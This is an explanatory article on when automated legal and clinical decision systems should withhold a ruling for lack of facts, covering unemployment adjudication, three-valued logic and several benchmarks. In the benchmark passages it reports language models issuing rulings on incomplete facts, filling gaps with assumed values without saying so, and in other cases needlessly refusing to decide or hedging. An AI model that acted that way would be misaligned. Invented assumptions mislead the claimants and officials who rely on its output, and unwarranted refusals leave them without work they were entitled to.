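# Information sufficiency in automated legal decisions: withholding a ruling when required facts are missing

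## Legal determinations and the rule against deciding without the facts

Information sufficiency in automated legal decision-making means that the available facts settle the outcome of a case under the governing rule. A system that respects this requirement rules only when they do. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the missing facts. The requirement now matters in practice because government agencies have begun testing language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on claims for public benefits, and these models tend to produce a ruling whether or not the facts support one.

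*Learning When Not to Decide* calls the tendency to issue a determination without the necessary facts "presumptuousness." Mohamed Afane, Derek Ouyang, Emily Robitschek and Daniel Ho, all of Stanford University, published the paper in April 2026 for that year's International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL) in Singapore. They describe the general failing as a well-known limitation of AI systems. Their contribution was to name it as a problem in legal adjudication and measure it there. Working with Colorado's labor department, they wrote unemployment cases that lacked legally necessary facts, and four commercial AI systems mostly ruled on them anyway.

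### How a determination is made

A determination is a decision that applies a legal rule to one person's case, for example by finding a worker eligible or ineligible for a benefit. It takes four steps, although experienced officials combine them. The official finds the rule that governs the case, breaks it into its requirements, matches the facts to each requirement, and draws the conclusion. The requirements are the conditions that a statute, regulation or binding precedent sets for an outcome.

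Some requirements, such as twenty weeks of employment, need only counting, while others, such as "good cause" for leaving a job, need judgment about the circumstances. For both kinds, the facts may show that the case meets the requirement, show that it does not, or leave the matter open. The third outcome is easy to overlook because the overall question ("is this person eligible?") seems to allow only a yes or a no.

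What counts as a fact also matters. The US Department of Labor's *Employment Security Manual Part V Section 6013* (2005) distinguishes evidentiary facts, which state agencies must obtain, from conclusions. In its example, it is an evidentiary fact that a worker destroyed the machine he was working on, and a conclusion that he lost his job for misconduct. When an employer writes "misconduct" on a form, the agency has a legal label but still does not know what happened.

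### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance pays temporary income support to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. In the United States, the federal government pays most of the administrative costs and sets the program's outline, while each state writes its own detailed eligibility law and decides the claims. The program is very large in bad years. Estimates of the number of recipients in 2020 range from 23.6 million, based on census records, to 45.4 million, based on tax records (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation as Due Process*).

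A case begins when a worker files a claim explaining how and why the job ended. The state notifies the employer, which can dispute the claim, typically by alleging that it fired the worker for cause or that the worker quit without a good reason. An adjudicator, the official who makes the first decision on the claim, then considers whether the worker earned enough during the relevant period and whether the worker was at fault for the separation. Either side can appeal the decision to an administrative law judge, who holds a hearing. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe this sequence in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, drawing on their work inside Colorado's agency.

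After receiving the two accounts, an official often has to do some fact-finding before deciding, by asking questions and requesting documents. An uncontested layoff needs little or no fact-finding, but a quit can need a great deal. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a claimant who mentions in passing some worries about staffing and safety. The adjudicator has to find out what those worries were before determining whether they were a legally good reason for leaving. The exchange can take weeks. Many of the adjudicators the researchers watched kept private spreadsheets of questions, which they copied and adapted as each case required.

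The claimant usually does not know which details matter in law, and the employer may characterize what happened instead of describing it. Files are therefore often incomplete at this stage, and much of an adjudicator's skill lies in noticing what is missing. In announcing a Labor Department research project on AI for adjudicators, Zeichner, Perez and colleagues proposed a model that would separate simple claims from those that need more fact-finding. This is a sufficiency check, though they presented it as a way to save time.

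### Language models and retrieval

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a description of a case and a question about it, the model produces a continuation that reads as an answer. It can do this without first checking each requirement in turn.

The model's training data may be out of date or may not include a particular state's law. Retrieval-augmented generation addresses this by searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and giving them to the model along with the question. In the Stanford study, the collection held Colorado's unemployment statutes and regulations and the official guidance that the state's adjudicators use. Retrieval is needed because Colorado's labor and employment code alone runs to nearly 400,000 words.

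Retrieval supplies the law, which completes the first step of a determination and helps with the second, but it cannot supply the facts of what happened between the worker and the employer. A model given the exact legal standard for misconduct can still apply it to an incomplete account of what happened. Afane and colleagues stress that access to the right documents does not by itself prevent presumptuous rulings.

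### The rule in plain words

Under the proposed rule, an automated legal decision system should issue a determination only if the available facts settle what the law requires. Otherwise, it should answer "inconclusive" and name what is missing. Roughly, a gap is a requirement that the facts leave open and on which the outcome depends. A sufficiency gate is a step that blocks any determination until the system has checked for gaps.

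The second half of the definition of a gap matters because many facts missing from a file would not affect the ruling. In many states, a worker who quits over bad conditions must first have tried to fix them. But if the worker left only because the job was boring, the adjudicator need not ask what the worker tried. Boredom is never good cause, so no answer could change the result. The example comes from the Department of Labor's handbook for grading states' decisions, revised in March 2012.

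Human officials have long been required to gather the facts before deciding. Under the federal standard, a state agency must obtain facts "sufficient reasonably to insure the payment of benefits when due" before it determines anyone's right to benefits. The agency must take the initiative in finding these facts and may not pass that duty to the worker or the employer. The standard also warns against investigations so exhaustive that they delay payment, so it does not justify continuing to ask questions just to be safe.

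The 2012 handbook also covers automated systems, which some states by then used to rule on limited issues, such as whether a claimant was available for work, based only on the claimant's answers to an automated questionnaire. The Department of Labor allowed this on the condition that the "facts must lead to only one conclusion on the issue"; if they did not, an adjudicator had to step in. This condition amounts to a sufficiency gate, though it was written for systems far simpler than a language model. Their designers chose the questions in advance and could work out which combinations of answers settled the issue. A language model receives a free-form account, so a person or system has to work out what is missing each time.

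The question has become more pressing as states short of federal money increasingly use AI to process claims, a trend described in The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net*.

### A pay cut in Colorado

Afane and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a case. An employer cuts a worker's hourly rate from $35 to $25, citing budget constraints, and says the cut is permanent. The worker quits on May 15, within one week after the cut took effect. The prevailing rate for the job in the area is $32 to $38 an hour. The question is whether the worker is eligible for benefits.

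According to the paper, two requirements decide the case. The reduction must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected to the new terms and not accepted them. The paper calls both requirements statutory, but the paragraph on pay cuts in Colorado's statute contains only the first. The second presumably comes from case law or from the state's internal adjudication guide, which the researchers could use but cannot publish. If the guide is its only source, the second requirement is weaker than a true requirement, but this discussion follows the paper and treats it as one.

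The first question is whether the pay cut was reasonable. Colorado law directs the adjudicator to consider four factors: whether the employer cut everyone in the same class of work or only this person, general economic conditions in the state, the employer's financial condition, and whether other workers in similar jobs agreed to the reduction. The cut is nearly 29 percent, and the new rate is $7 below the bottom of the local range. The local pay rate is not one of the four factors, but the list is open-ended, so an adjudicator may weigh this striking difference. Of the four, the story touches only on the employer's finances, and "budget constraints" is closer to a label than to evidence. The adjudicator can look up economic conditions, but only the parties can say who else took a cut and whether they agreed to it. Afane and colleagues treat it as a gap when a case description omits a factor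 that a statute requires the adjudicator to consider.

An experienced adjudicator might reply, defensibly, that a cut this deep, to a rate this far below the market, is unreasonable whoever else had to take it, but that would not settle the case, because the story does not mention any objection. One could argue that quitting within a week was the objection, but the requirement as the paper states it has two parts, and a worker who leaves in silence has arguably refused the new terms without objecting to them. The missing objection might also be excused. The Department of Labor's general guidance on quits accepts that a worker need not have tried to resolve the problem if the attempt would clearly have been futile, and this employer had called the cut permanent. Whether Colorado would accept that excuse is a further legal question, but nobody can raise it until someone has asked the worker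 what was said.

The two answers below are illustrations, not the output of any system. The first goes straight to a ruling, and the second has passed through a sufficiency gate.

| Direct answer (illustration) | Gated answer (illustration) |
|---|---|
| The claimant is eligible. The employer cut the hourly rate from $35 to $25, a reduction of nearly 29 percent, and the new rate is $7 below the bottom of the local range. A permanent cut of that size is unreasonable, and the claimant left within a week of it. Colorado law therefore entitles the claimant to benefits. | Inconclusive. The file establishes the size and permanence of the cut, the local rate and the date of the quit. It does not show whether the claimant objected to the new rate before leaving. It also does not show whether the employer cut the pay of others in the same kind of job, whether they agreed, or what the budget constraints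 were. Ask the claimant: what did you tell your employer about the new rate, and when? Ask the employer: whose pay did you cut, who accepted, and what figures lay behind the decision? |

The direct answer reads well, and every fact in it is true. The same would be true of an answer that found the claimant ineligible because the employer had a budgetary reason and nothing shows that the claimant objected. Both answers fit the same file, which suggests that the file does not settle the case.

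An adjudicator who receives the direct answer can sign it or redo the case. Checking the stated reasons will not reveal the defect, because those reasons are sound and the problem is a question the answer omits. To find it, the adjudicator has to list the requirements and compare them with the file, which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save. If the adjudicator signs anyway, the decision would fail a federal quality review whichever way it went. The Department of Labor scores determinations out of 100, and the passing score is 95. When a critical fact from the claimant is missing and nobody made a reasonable attempt to get it, the claimant-information score drops from 15 to 10 and the score for applying the law drops from 45 to 30, so the total is at most 80. Reviewers mark the application of law "Questionable" in such a case because no one can establish whether the ruling was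 right without the missing fact.

The gated answer gives no ruling, but it gives the adjudicator questions to send to the claimant and the employer the same morning. If the claimant produces an email refusing the new rate and the employer concedes that it cut nobody else's pay, the case for benefits is strong. The case is weaker if the claimant told a manager that the new rate was fine and left a few days later for some other reason. An adjudicator who disagrees with the list, and thinks the cut was unreasonable whatever the replies, can strike the questions about coworkers and ask only about the claimant's objection. Afane and colleagues see this as the main advantage for human oversight, and they draw on earlier research in which people caught and overrode a system's errors when it signaled its uncertainty clearly.

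The list can still be too short. In a pay-cut case, the Colorado Court of Appeals (1986) held that a reduction was unreasonable because the employer had never told the worker that her performance was unsatisfactory, so she had no chance to correct the problem and keep the higher rate. The court set aside the state commission's order and sent the case back for an award of full benefits. Notice of poor performance is not among the four factors in the statute, and the gated answer above does not include a question about it. An adjudicator who knew the ruling and suspected that "budget constraints" was a polite way of describing a complaint about this one worker would ask whether the employer had given her notice.

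## When the facts are sufficient

Afane and colleagues state the rule in symbols. The system extracts the facts, F, from the description of a case and derives the requirements, R, from the legal materials. The gap set, G, consists of the requirements that the facts do not satisfy:

G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by F}

The system may issue a determination only if G is empty.

The phrase "not satisfied" covers two different situations. The file may lack the facts that bear on a requirement, or it may contain facts showing that the claimant fails it. The worker in the earlier example who quits out of boredom is in the second situation. Boredom is never good cause, so the good-cause requirement is not satisfied and enters G, and the system returns "inconclusive." Further questions from the adjudicator won't change that result, because the facts already in the file show that the requirement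 fails. Read literally, the definition allows a system to grant benefits but never to refuse them, because every refusal rests on a failed requirement and every failed requirement counts as a gap.

If R contains the conditions for disqualification instead of those for eligibility, the system can disqualify a worker but can't rule for one who fails a condition. One of the Stanford test cases concerns a worker fired over a non-prescribed controlled substance. Five statutory requirements apply. If all five must hold before the worker loses benefits, a worker who had a prescription fails one and should keep the benefits, but the formula again reports a gap.

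The researchers probably used "satisfied" to mean that the file contains enough to assess the requirement, since they describe gaps as requirements that lack adequate support. Their system also cannot be applying the word literally, because it reached the right result in 90 percent of the ineligible cases. Still, its fact-checking step has only two labels, "satisfied" and "unaddressed," and neither fits a requirement that the facts show is not met, so the language model has to handle such requirements without a label.

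### Met, failed or unknown

The fix is to mark each requirement as met, failed or unknown, where unknown means that the facts leave it open. Only an unknown requirement can be a gap.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) defines the same division exactly for contract clauses. A clause entails a statement if the clause cannot be true while the statement is false. It contradicts the statement if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise, the relation is neutral. These relations can also be applied to the facts of a claim. A requirement is met if the facts entail it, failed if they contradict it, and unknown if the relation is neutral.

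The distinction also determines what an official does next. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tests language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears procurement disputes. One system in the paper has a separate label for "undecidable" allegations because, the paper explains, an unfounded allegation leads to dismissal, while one without enough detail would normally lead to a request to supplement the appeal or to a ruling on evidence. A system with one label for both would dismiss appeals that needed only another document.

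Three statuses bring out an asymmetry between granting and denying. Suppose a benefit has five requirements and the claimant needs all of them. A grant takes five findings of "met." A denial takes one finding of "failed," after which the other four no longer matter. Since each requirement can have any of three statuses, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns. Exactly one supports a grant. Another 31 contain no failed requirement but at least one unknown, so they leave the case open, and the remaining 211 support a denial. (These are counts of patterns and not probabilities. Most real claimants may well meet most requirements.)

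An adjudicator can therefore properly deny a claim with far fewer facts than a grant would require. If a system mislabels one unknown requirement as failed, it denies the claim immediately, regardless of the other facts. Mislabeling one as met leads to a premature grant only if every other requirement is met or also mislabeled as met. The reverse applies where the law disqualifies a worker only if the conduct meets every element of an offense, since one failed element is then enough to clear the worker.

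It is hard to say how often language models confuse the two statuses, because only one small test separates them. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh, in *Identifying Semantic Gaps between Legal Case Descriptions and Logical Fact Formulas* (2026), distinguish legal conditions that a case description contradicts from conditions that it doesn't mention. In their example, a rule applies to turning left into a side road. The driver wanted to turn right, which contradicts one condition, and another is left open because the description doesn't mention a side road. They tested four models on six German traffic cases containing a single contradicted condition. All four models found it, but each also wrongly applied the label once. Legal experts had not checked the answer key, so the test shows little more than that the error occurs.

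### Combining the statuses

Most legal rules join their requirements with "and," "or" and "not," so a system needs a way to compute the status of the whole rule from the statuses of its parts. The logician Stephen Kleene published tables that can do this in 1938, for reasoning about computations that may have no defined result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*, the tables use the same arithmetic as ordinary logic. If met is 1, failed is 0 and unknown is ½, then "and" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the value from 1, so unknown stays unknown.

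| and | met | unknown | failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **met** | met | unknown | failed |
| **unknown** | unknown | unknown | failed |
| **failed** | failed | failed | failed |

| or | met | unknown | failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **met** | met | met | met |
| **unknown** | met | unknown | unknown |
| **failed** | met | unknown | failed |

Under a simplified rule, a worker is eligible if she earned enough wages and either was laid off or quit with good cause. Payroll records show enough wages. Both sides agree that she resigned, so there was no layoff. Her only explanation is "problems with staffing and safety," which leaves good cause unknown. With no layoff and good cause unknown, the "or" part is unknown. The "and" requires both parts, so the whole rule is unknown even though the wage condition is met. The system returns "inconclusive" and requests details about the staffing and safety problems.

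If one fact were different, the agency would not need to resolve the question. If her wages had fallen short, the "and" would combine failed with unknown and give failed, so the agency could deny the claim without asking why she left. If the employer had laid her off, the "or" would give met, and she would be eligible whatever she thought of the staffing. The tables already improve on a checklist that requires every entry, which would withhold a ruling in both cases.

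### Where the tables defer needlessly

They do not always do well enough. Suppose that a state judges quits and dismissals by different standards:

(quit and good cause) or (not quit and no misconduct)

A worker's job ended on the day she complained about a machine with a broken guard. The agency has established that the danger would have been good cause to quit, and that she committed no misconduct. Nobody recorded whether she quit or her employer fired her.

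"Quit" is unknown, so by the tables the first bracket, which combines unknown with met, is unknown. "Not quit" is also unknown, which makes the second bracket unknown. Joining two unknowns with "or" gives unknown, so the system defers. But she is eligible either way, because if she quit, she had good cause, and if she did not, there was no misconduct. Asking her whether she quit would delay the payment and could not change the result.

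The tables go wrong here because they evaluate each bracket separately. "Unknown" means only that the file doesn't show whether she quit. Exactly one of "quit" and "not quit" must still be true, but once both become "unknown," the calculation loses that link.

Designers of electronic circuits have known about this fault since the 1940s and call it a hazard. *On the complexity of hazard-free circuits* (Ikenmeyer, Komarath and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a multiplexer, a component that passes on one of two inputs depending on a third, the selector. If both inputs are 1, the output should be 1 whatever the selector's value, but in the simplest design an unstable selector makes the output unstable. The eligibility rule has the same form, with "quit" as the selector.

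The fix is to add the seemingly redundant clause "or (good cause and no misconduct)." When every fact is known, it changes nothing, since anyone who satisfies it already satisfies one of the other two brackets. When "quit" is unknown, both conditions in the new bracket are still met, so the whole rule comes out as met. Ikenmeyer and colleagues credit David Huffman with proving in 1957 that every yes/no rule has a version free of such faults, known as hazards. *Notes on Hazard-Free Circuits* (2020) gives the condition for circuits built from "and," "or" and "not," with "not" applied only to the inputs. The circuit must produce all of the rule's prime implicants and prime implicates. In legal terms, the drafter has to spell out every minimal combination of facts that guarantees eligibility and every minimal combination that rules it out. Statutes are not written that way, so a direct translation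 of one will probably contain hazards.

### Testing every completion

A stricter test avoids the problem without any rewriting. It considers every completion, meaning every way of filling in the missing facts with possible values. If all completions lead to the same outcome, the facts are sufficient and that outcome is the determination. Otherwise, the answer is "inconclusive." Ikenmeyer and colleagues define a hazard-free circuit the same way.

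This also gives the word "gap" an exact meaning. An unknown requirement is a gap if two completions that differ only in that requirement lead to different outcomes. So it is unknown whether the worker with the broken machine guard quit, but that is not a gap. If the missing facts can vary independently, an insufficient file always has at least one gap. Such a file has one completion that makes the claimant eligible and another that does not. If we turn the first into the second by changing one fact at a time, the outcome must change at some step, and the fact changed at that step is a gap. The Stanford rule, which allows a determination only when G is empty, can therefore stay as written if G is the set of gaps in this sense.

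If n yes/no facts are missing, there are up to 2ⁿ completions: 16 for four facts, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. An adjudicator has only one file to decide, and a computer can check sixteen completions instantly. Preparing a rule in advance for every possible file can be much harder. Ikenmeyer and colleagues proved that some rules that are quick to apply to complete facts have only exponentially large hazard-free versions. They also proved that finding out whether a circuit contains any hazard is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

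It is harder to decide which completions count as possible. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they relabeled clauses from real non-disclosure agreements under their strict definitions. The earlier labels reflected ordinary legal interpretation, and 71 clauses moved from "entailed" to "neutral." One of these clauses lets a recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed." It follows that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement if we assume that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which many lawyers would do without noticing. The two annotators agreed on 81 percent of labels, and their disagreements clustered at the boundary between "entailed" and "neutral."

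The choice of assumptions strongly affects the error rates. When Wang and colleagues asked five language models directly, the models called a neutral case entailed in 12 to 30 percent of all samples. Translating the text into logic and running it through a solver, a program that checks whether statements can all be true together, cut that to between 1 and 13 percent. But the solver pipeline called entailed cases neutral in 5 to 27 percent of samples, compared with 1 to 10 percent for the models asked directly. Many of those errors came from translations that left out an assumption a reader would supply. A solver that lacks this background knowledge counts absurd scenarios as possible, so it withholds a ruling.

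An automated legal system therefore needs an explicit list of the facts it may assume. In some of their experiments, Afane and colleagues told the models to assume that a claimant was able to work, was available for work and had earned enough, unless the description indicated otherwise. Each assumption rules out some completions of the facts. The law, rather than the logic, determines whether an agency may make the same assumptions about a real claimant.

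### The test in clinical scoring

Medicine allows a cleaner test of information sufficiency than law does, because many clinical decisions depend on point scores with published thresholds. In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) wrote 94 cases based on 16 such scores. They asked eight language models, the newest from late 2025, whether each patient met a criterion, and allowed the answers "Met," "Not met" and "Unable to determine."

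When a rule compares a score with a threshold T, a system can check whether the facts are sufficient without listing every possible combination of missing facts. Let S_min be the total if every missing item adds as few points as it can, and S_max the total if every missing item adds as many as it can. The available facts are sufficient if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T, and insufficient if S_min < T ≤ S_max.

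The CHADS₂ score for stroke risk, for example, gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. A 65-year-old with a previous stroke is therefore at high risk even if the notes omit the other conditions, since the total must lie between 2 and 5. (The paper gives the range as 3 to 5, apparently by mistake, but the verdict is the same.) If the notes didn't show whether the patient had had a stroke, the range would be 0 to 5, and no one could tell whether the risk was high.

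The benchmark has 32 complete cases, 30 incomplete cases that can still be decided from the available facts, and 32 incomplete cases that cannot. Before the test, each model explained each scoring system, and the researchers tested it only on the systems whose explanations a physician judged correct, so ignorance of the rules cannot explain the errors. One prompt asked only for the judgment, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third added a stern warning to choose "Unable to determine" when unsure. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the eight models.

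| Prompt | Complete | Incomplete but settled | Incomplete and open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment only | 93–100% | 80–100% | 11–64% |
| Step by step | 96–100% | 79–100% | 36–73% |
| Step by step, with warning | 96–100% | 62–100% | 43–86% |

The models applied the scores almost perfectly when the information was complete, but often gave an answer even when information was missing. GPT-5.2 rose from 11 percent to 57 percent when it reasoned step by step. In 102 of the 125 wrong answers under the step-by-step prompt, the model filled in a missing value with a plausible one. In another 18, it treated the incompleteness itself as decisive, for instance by refusing to judge at all.

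Both errors appear in the published examples. Gemini 3 Pro was given a patient with pancreatitis who had four normal findings and four missing laboratory values. Three abnormal findings would make the case severe. The model correctly worked out that three of the four missing values would have to be abnormal, but it judged this unlikely because the known findings were normal, and it answered "Not met." GPT-5.2 was given a newborn whose known items totaled 7 on the Apgar scale, where 7 counts as normal. The missing item, muscle tone, could only add points, yet the model answered "Unable to determine."

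The question was whether the patient met the criterion, and the hospital could still order the four blood tests. A clinician might have some sympathy with Gemini's answer, because three abnormal results out of four may well have been improbable and doctors often act on probabilities. The all-completions test is designed to ignore likelihood, which suits a decision-maker who can still obtain the missing fact. It is less suitable when nobody can, and the law then relies on the burden of proof.

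Watanabe and colleagues found that, across models and prompts, higher accuracy on the open cases tended to go with lower accuracy on the settled ones (a rank correlation of −0.45). They call this trade-off inevitable, but their data don't establish that. Gemini 3 Pro got every settled case right under all three prompts while its accuracy on the open cases rose from 43 to 67 percent. The comparison with human experts is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers assumed perfect human performance rather than measuring it. Finally, a point score is far easier to work out mentally than a statute full of exceptions, so these results may overstate how well the models would do legal work.

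### Programs that took silence for "no"

Programmers who put legislation into code ran into the problem forty years earlier. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated much of the 1981 Act into rules for Prolog, a programming language whose statements have the form "A if B and C." For instance, a person is a British citizen if she was born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect and a parent was then a citizen or settled there. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in the summer of 1983 without expert legal help. The full Act came to about 500 rules, and about 150 of them ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

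When the program needed a fact about a person, it prompted the user for it. To establish whether Peter was a citizen, it requested his date and place of birth, then his father's name, then details about the father. The user could type "why" to see which rule had led to a question. For vague conditions, the researchers chose a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." This answer is close to the output of a sufficiency gate because it states the unresolved requirement and leaves it for a person to decide.

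The program handled conditions containing "not" differently, using negation as failure, under which "not Q" holds whenever every attempt to show Q fails. This rests on the closed-world assumption, which the researchers stated as "Anything which is not known is assumed to be false." The assumption suits many exceptions, where the general rule applies if nothing shows that a person falls under the exception.

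For abandoned babies, however, it produced the opposite of what Parliament intended. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown." The natural translation has a double negative: the child is a citizen if the program cannot show that the child was *not* born to a qualifying parent. If both parents are unknown and the program treats both negatives as failure to prove, it cannot show that a parent qualifies, so it infers that neither does. This inference counts as showing the contrary, so the program concludes that the baby is not a citizen.

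Sergot and colleagues fixed the rule by letting the program find against the child only after someone had identified both parents and users had supplied facts showing that neither qualified. They called this treatment "not entirely satisfactory," though reasonable in practice. The nationality program also complicates Afane and colleagues' account, in which early legal expert systems deferred when a required fact was unavailable. It did ask for many missing facts, but when a condition was negated, it could draw a conclusion from a fact's absence.

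A set of rules stating when someone is a citizen does not by itself establish that nobody else is, but a program using negation as failure draws that conclusion whether or not the drafters meant it. Robert Kowalski, who helped write the program, later suggested a general safeguard in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989). Programmers would have to declare explicitly when a definition is complete, and the program would infer "not" from failure only for terms with such a declaration. Commercial rule software has since allowed for missing values too. In Oracle's Intelligent Advisor, a true-or-false attribute can also be "Uncertain" or "Unknown."

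In benefits cases, the closed-world default is dangerous partly because its effect depends on wording that claimants will never see. Suppose an employer fires a worker and the file contains nothing about her conduct. One programmer writes "eligible if fired and not guilty of misconduct." The program cannot prove misconduct, so it grants her benefits. Another writes "ineligible if fired and not blameless." The program cannot prove she was blameless, so it denies them. If "blameless" means "not guilty of misconduct," the two rules agree whenever the facts are known. When the file lacks facts about her conduct, they give opposite rulings because the programmers phrased them differently. The Act's rule on abandoned babies also decides cases when facts are missing, but Parliament chose that default openly and chose whom it would favor.

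The default also assumes a complete record. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) states that the absence of a fact from a record justifies "no" only if the record is complete and its scope covers the whole question. A state's full wage records might justify finding that a worker had no covered wages there last spring, but not that she earned nothing, since she may have worked in another state. An unemployment file in its first weeks rarely meets that condition for questions about how the job ended.

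Language models make the closed-world error even though no one programmed them to. Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of examples that shared the same question and listed facts and differed only in the record's coverage. Across three model families, the most common failure was treating a partial record as complete when the wording only implied that it was partial. The models were much better at recognizing implicitly complete records. Changing the prompt mostly replaced unjustified "no" answers with unjustified "unknown" answers.

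## Missing facts, conflicting accounts, vague standards and missing law

A requirement can be unknown for four different reasons. The table shows them in the Colorado pay-cut case, with some details added for illustration.

| Why the requirement is open | In the pay-cut case | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is absent | Nobody recorded what the worker told the employer about the new rate | Ask |
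| Accounts conflict | The worker claims to have refused the new rate, and the manager claims the worker accepted it | Weigh the evidence or investigate |
| The standard is vague | Everyone agrees on the facts but not on whether they make the cut "unreasonable" | Judge |
| The law is missing or unsettled | Nobody can find a rule on whether quitting counts as an objection | Research, and if that fails, report that the point is unsettled |

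If a system returns "inconclusive" in all four situations without distinguishing them, the adjudicator has to guess what to do next. They might waste time on legal research when the missing fact is what the worker told the manager, or on another interview when the problem is that "unreasonable" is vague.

### Absent facts

Missing facts are the easiest of these problems to test, because a researcher can write a complete case and then delete a fact. Afane and colleagues built their Colorado cases this way. They acknowledge that real files are messier, with ambiguous information, conflicting accounts and facts whose legal relevance is disputed.

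*InsufficiencyBench* (2026) applies the same method to requests for legal advice, which often leave out facts that determine the answer. It has 58 complete base queries and 144 deficient variants. Practising attorneys annotated both sets, which together cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. The taxonomy has eight categories of missing element and three structures, called switch, gating and fatal prerequisite. The names suggest the following distinctions, illustrated with examples from unemployment law that are not from the benchmark.

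- **Switch:** the missing fact selects which rule applies. A worker asks about benefits without mentioning whether they quit or the employer fired them, which the law judges by different standards.
- **Gating:** the missing fact decides whether a body of law applies at all. A delivery driver asks about benefits without mentioning whether they were an employee or an independent contractor.
- **Fatal prerequisite:** the missing fact concerns a condition whose failure defeats the claim, however strong the rest of it is. A worker asks how to win an appeal but leaves out the date of the decision, and the deadline may have passed.

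When a missing fact determines which answer applies, an adviser can often answer both ways ("if you quit, then…; if they fired you, then…"). That works less well when the missing fact is whether a deadline has passed, because a page of advice on winning the appeal may be useless to the reader.

The benchmark scores how well a model names the missing elements, using a measure called F2. It combines precision (P), the share of the elements a model lists that really are missing, with recall (R), the share of the missing elements that it lists:

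F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

F2 is the β = 2 case of a general formula, (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), in which a larger β gives recall more weight. Suppose a query lacks four facts. One model lists ten items, including all four, which gives it a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F2 of 0.77. Another lists a single item, correctly, which gives it a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F2 of 0.29. Under the more common F1, which weights precision and recall equally, the scores would be 0.57 and 0.40. F2 therefore penalizes missed facts more than unnecessary questions. That suits legal advice, where an extra question takes the user a moment and a missed fact can make the advice wrong.

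None of the ten frontier models had an F2 score above 0.46, and their median recall of the missing elements was 0.44. The F2 score alone does not show how a model failed. If it comes from pooled counts, a model could score 0.46 by finding every missing element while only about one in seven of its listed items was relevant, or by listing nothing irrelevant but missing about 60 percent of the elements. The models either hedged indiscriminately or answered using assumptions they had made up, without saying so. No model both flagged the gaps in deficient queries and answered the complete ones directly.

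*InsufficiencyBench* describes itself as the first legal benchmark for missing information in the query. The Colorado cases, published four months earlier, come close to that description but are scored differently. Afane and colleagues counted an answer of "inconclusive" on an incomplete case as correct, whether or not the system named the right missing facts. *InsufficiencyBench* grades the list of missing facts, which is the part of the answer an adjudicator would use.

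### Conflicting accounts

When the worker and the employer disagree, the file contains evidence, and sometimes the adjudicator can resolve the conflict without asking anyone. A dated email refusing the new rate outweighs a manager's recollection, months later, that the worker seemed happy with it. If the file contains only one person's word against another's, the adjudicator has to look for more evidence, such as a witness.

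Afane and colleagues note that state agencies' guides tell adjudicators how to weigh conflicting evidence, but the system they built does not attempt this. If a disputed fact could change the outcome, the system treats a direct conflict over it as a gap and refers the matter for fact-finding. This seems wise because it keeps a language model from deciding which account to believe, but it also sends back some disputes that an official could settle from the case file.

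Many conflicts between accounts don't need to be settled, because the all-completions test applies to them too. If the rule gives the same outcome on each side's account, the disagreement does not matter. In the Colorado Court of Appeals' *Rulon v. Industrial Commission* (1986), the supermarket pay-cut case described earlier, the worker resigned the day after a heated conversation with the office manager. The state commission found that she would have stayed despite the argument if the store had not cut her pay. An adjudicator who accepted that finding would have had little reason to investigate who started the argument.

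In other conflicts, the parties agree on what happened but disagree about how to label it. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *Colorado Employment Security Act 2021* (2021) defines insubordination to include "deliberate disobedience of a reasonable instruction." Suppose an employer alleges insubordination and the worker denies it, but both agree that the worker refused to run a machine with a broken guard. Their dispute is about whether the instruction was reasonable, so interviewing them again about the refusal would not resolve it.

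Language models have trouble with conflicting accounts partly because they tend to accept what users tell them. *DLawBench* (2026) tests models as legal advisers over several turns of conversation and keeps the client's beliefs separate from the court record. Models may base their analysis on the client's story, including any misunderstanding of the law, and then present the result as a professional conclusion. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.562 on the benchmark's "Resolution" measure. Models on the benchmark also did worse with the clients who most needed guidance, so a test using only cooperative, well-informed clients would overestimate their performance.

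General fact-checking systems struggle with both missing and conflicting evidence. The AVeriTeC shared task, a competition in checking claims against evidence, has a separate label for each. In its second edition, no system scored above 0.1 on those two labels, according to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026).

### Vague standards

Even when the facts are complete and undisputed, it can be unclear whether a legal requirement is met, because people can reasonably disagree about what its words cover. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues give the example of a traffic rule that applies on a "main road." The road in their example is 7.6 metres wide and counts as a main road under some reasonable readings of the term but not others.

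One paper calls a condition open-textured if it is true under at least one reasonable interpretation of the case description and false under at least one other. A condition is unmentioned if no reasonable interpretation makes it either true or false. In the paper's small traffic-law test, the answer key had four open-textured conditions. GPT-4.1 found three of them, and the other three models found two each. Four conditions are too few to rank the models, but the results show that models can miss such conditions.

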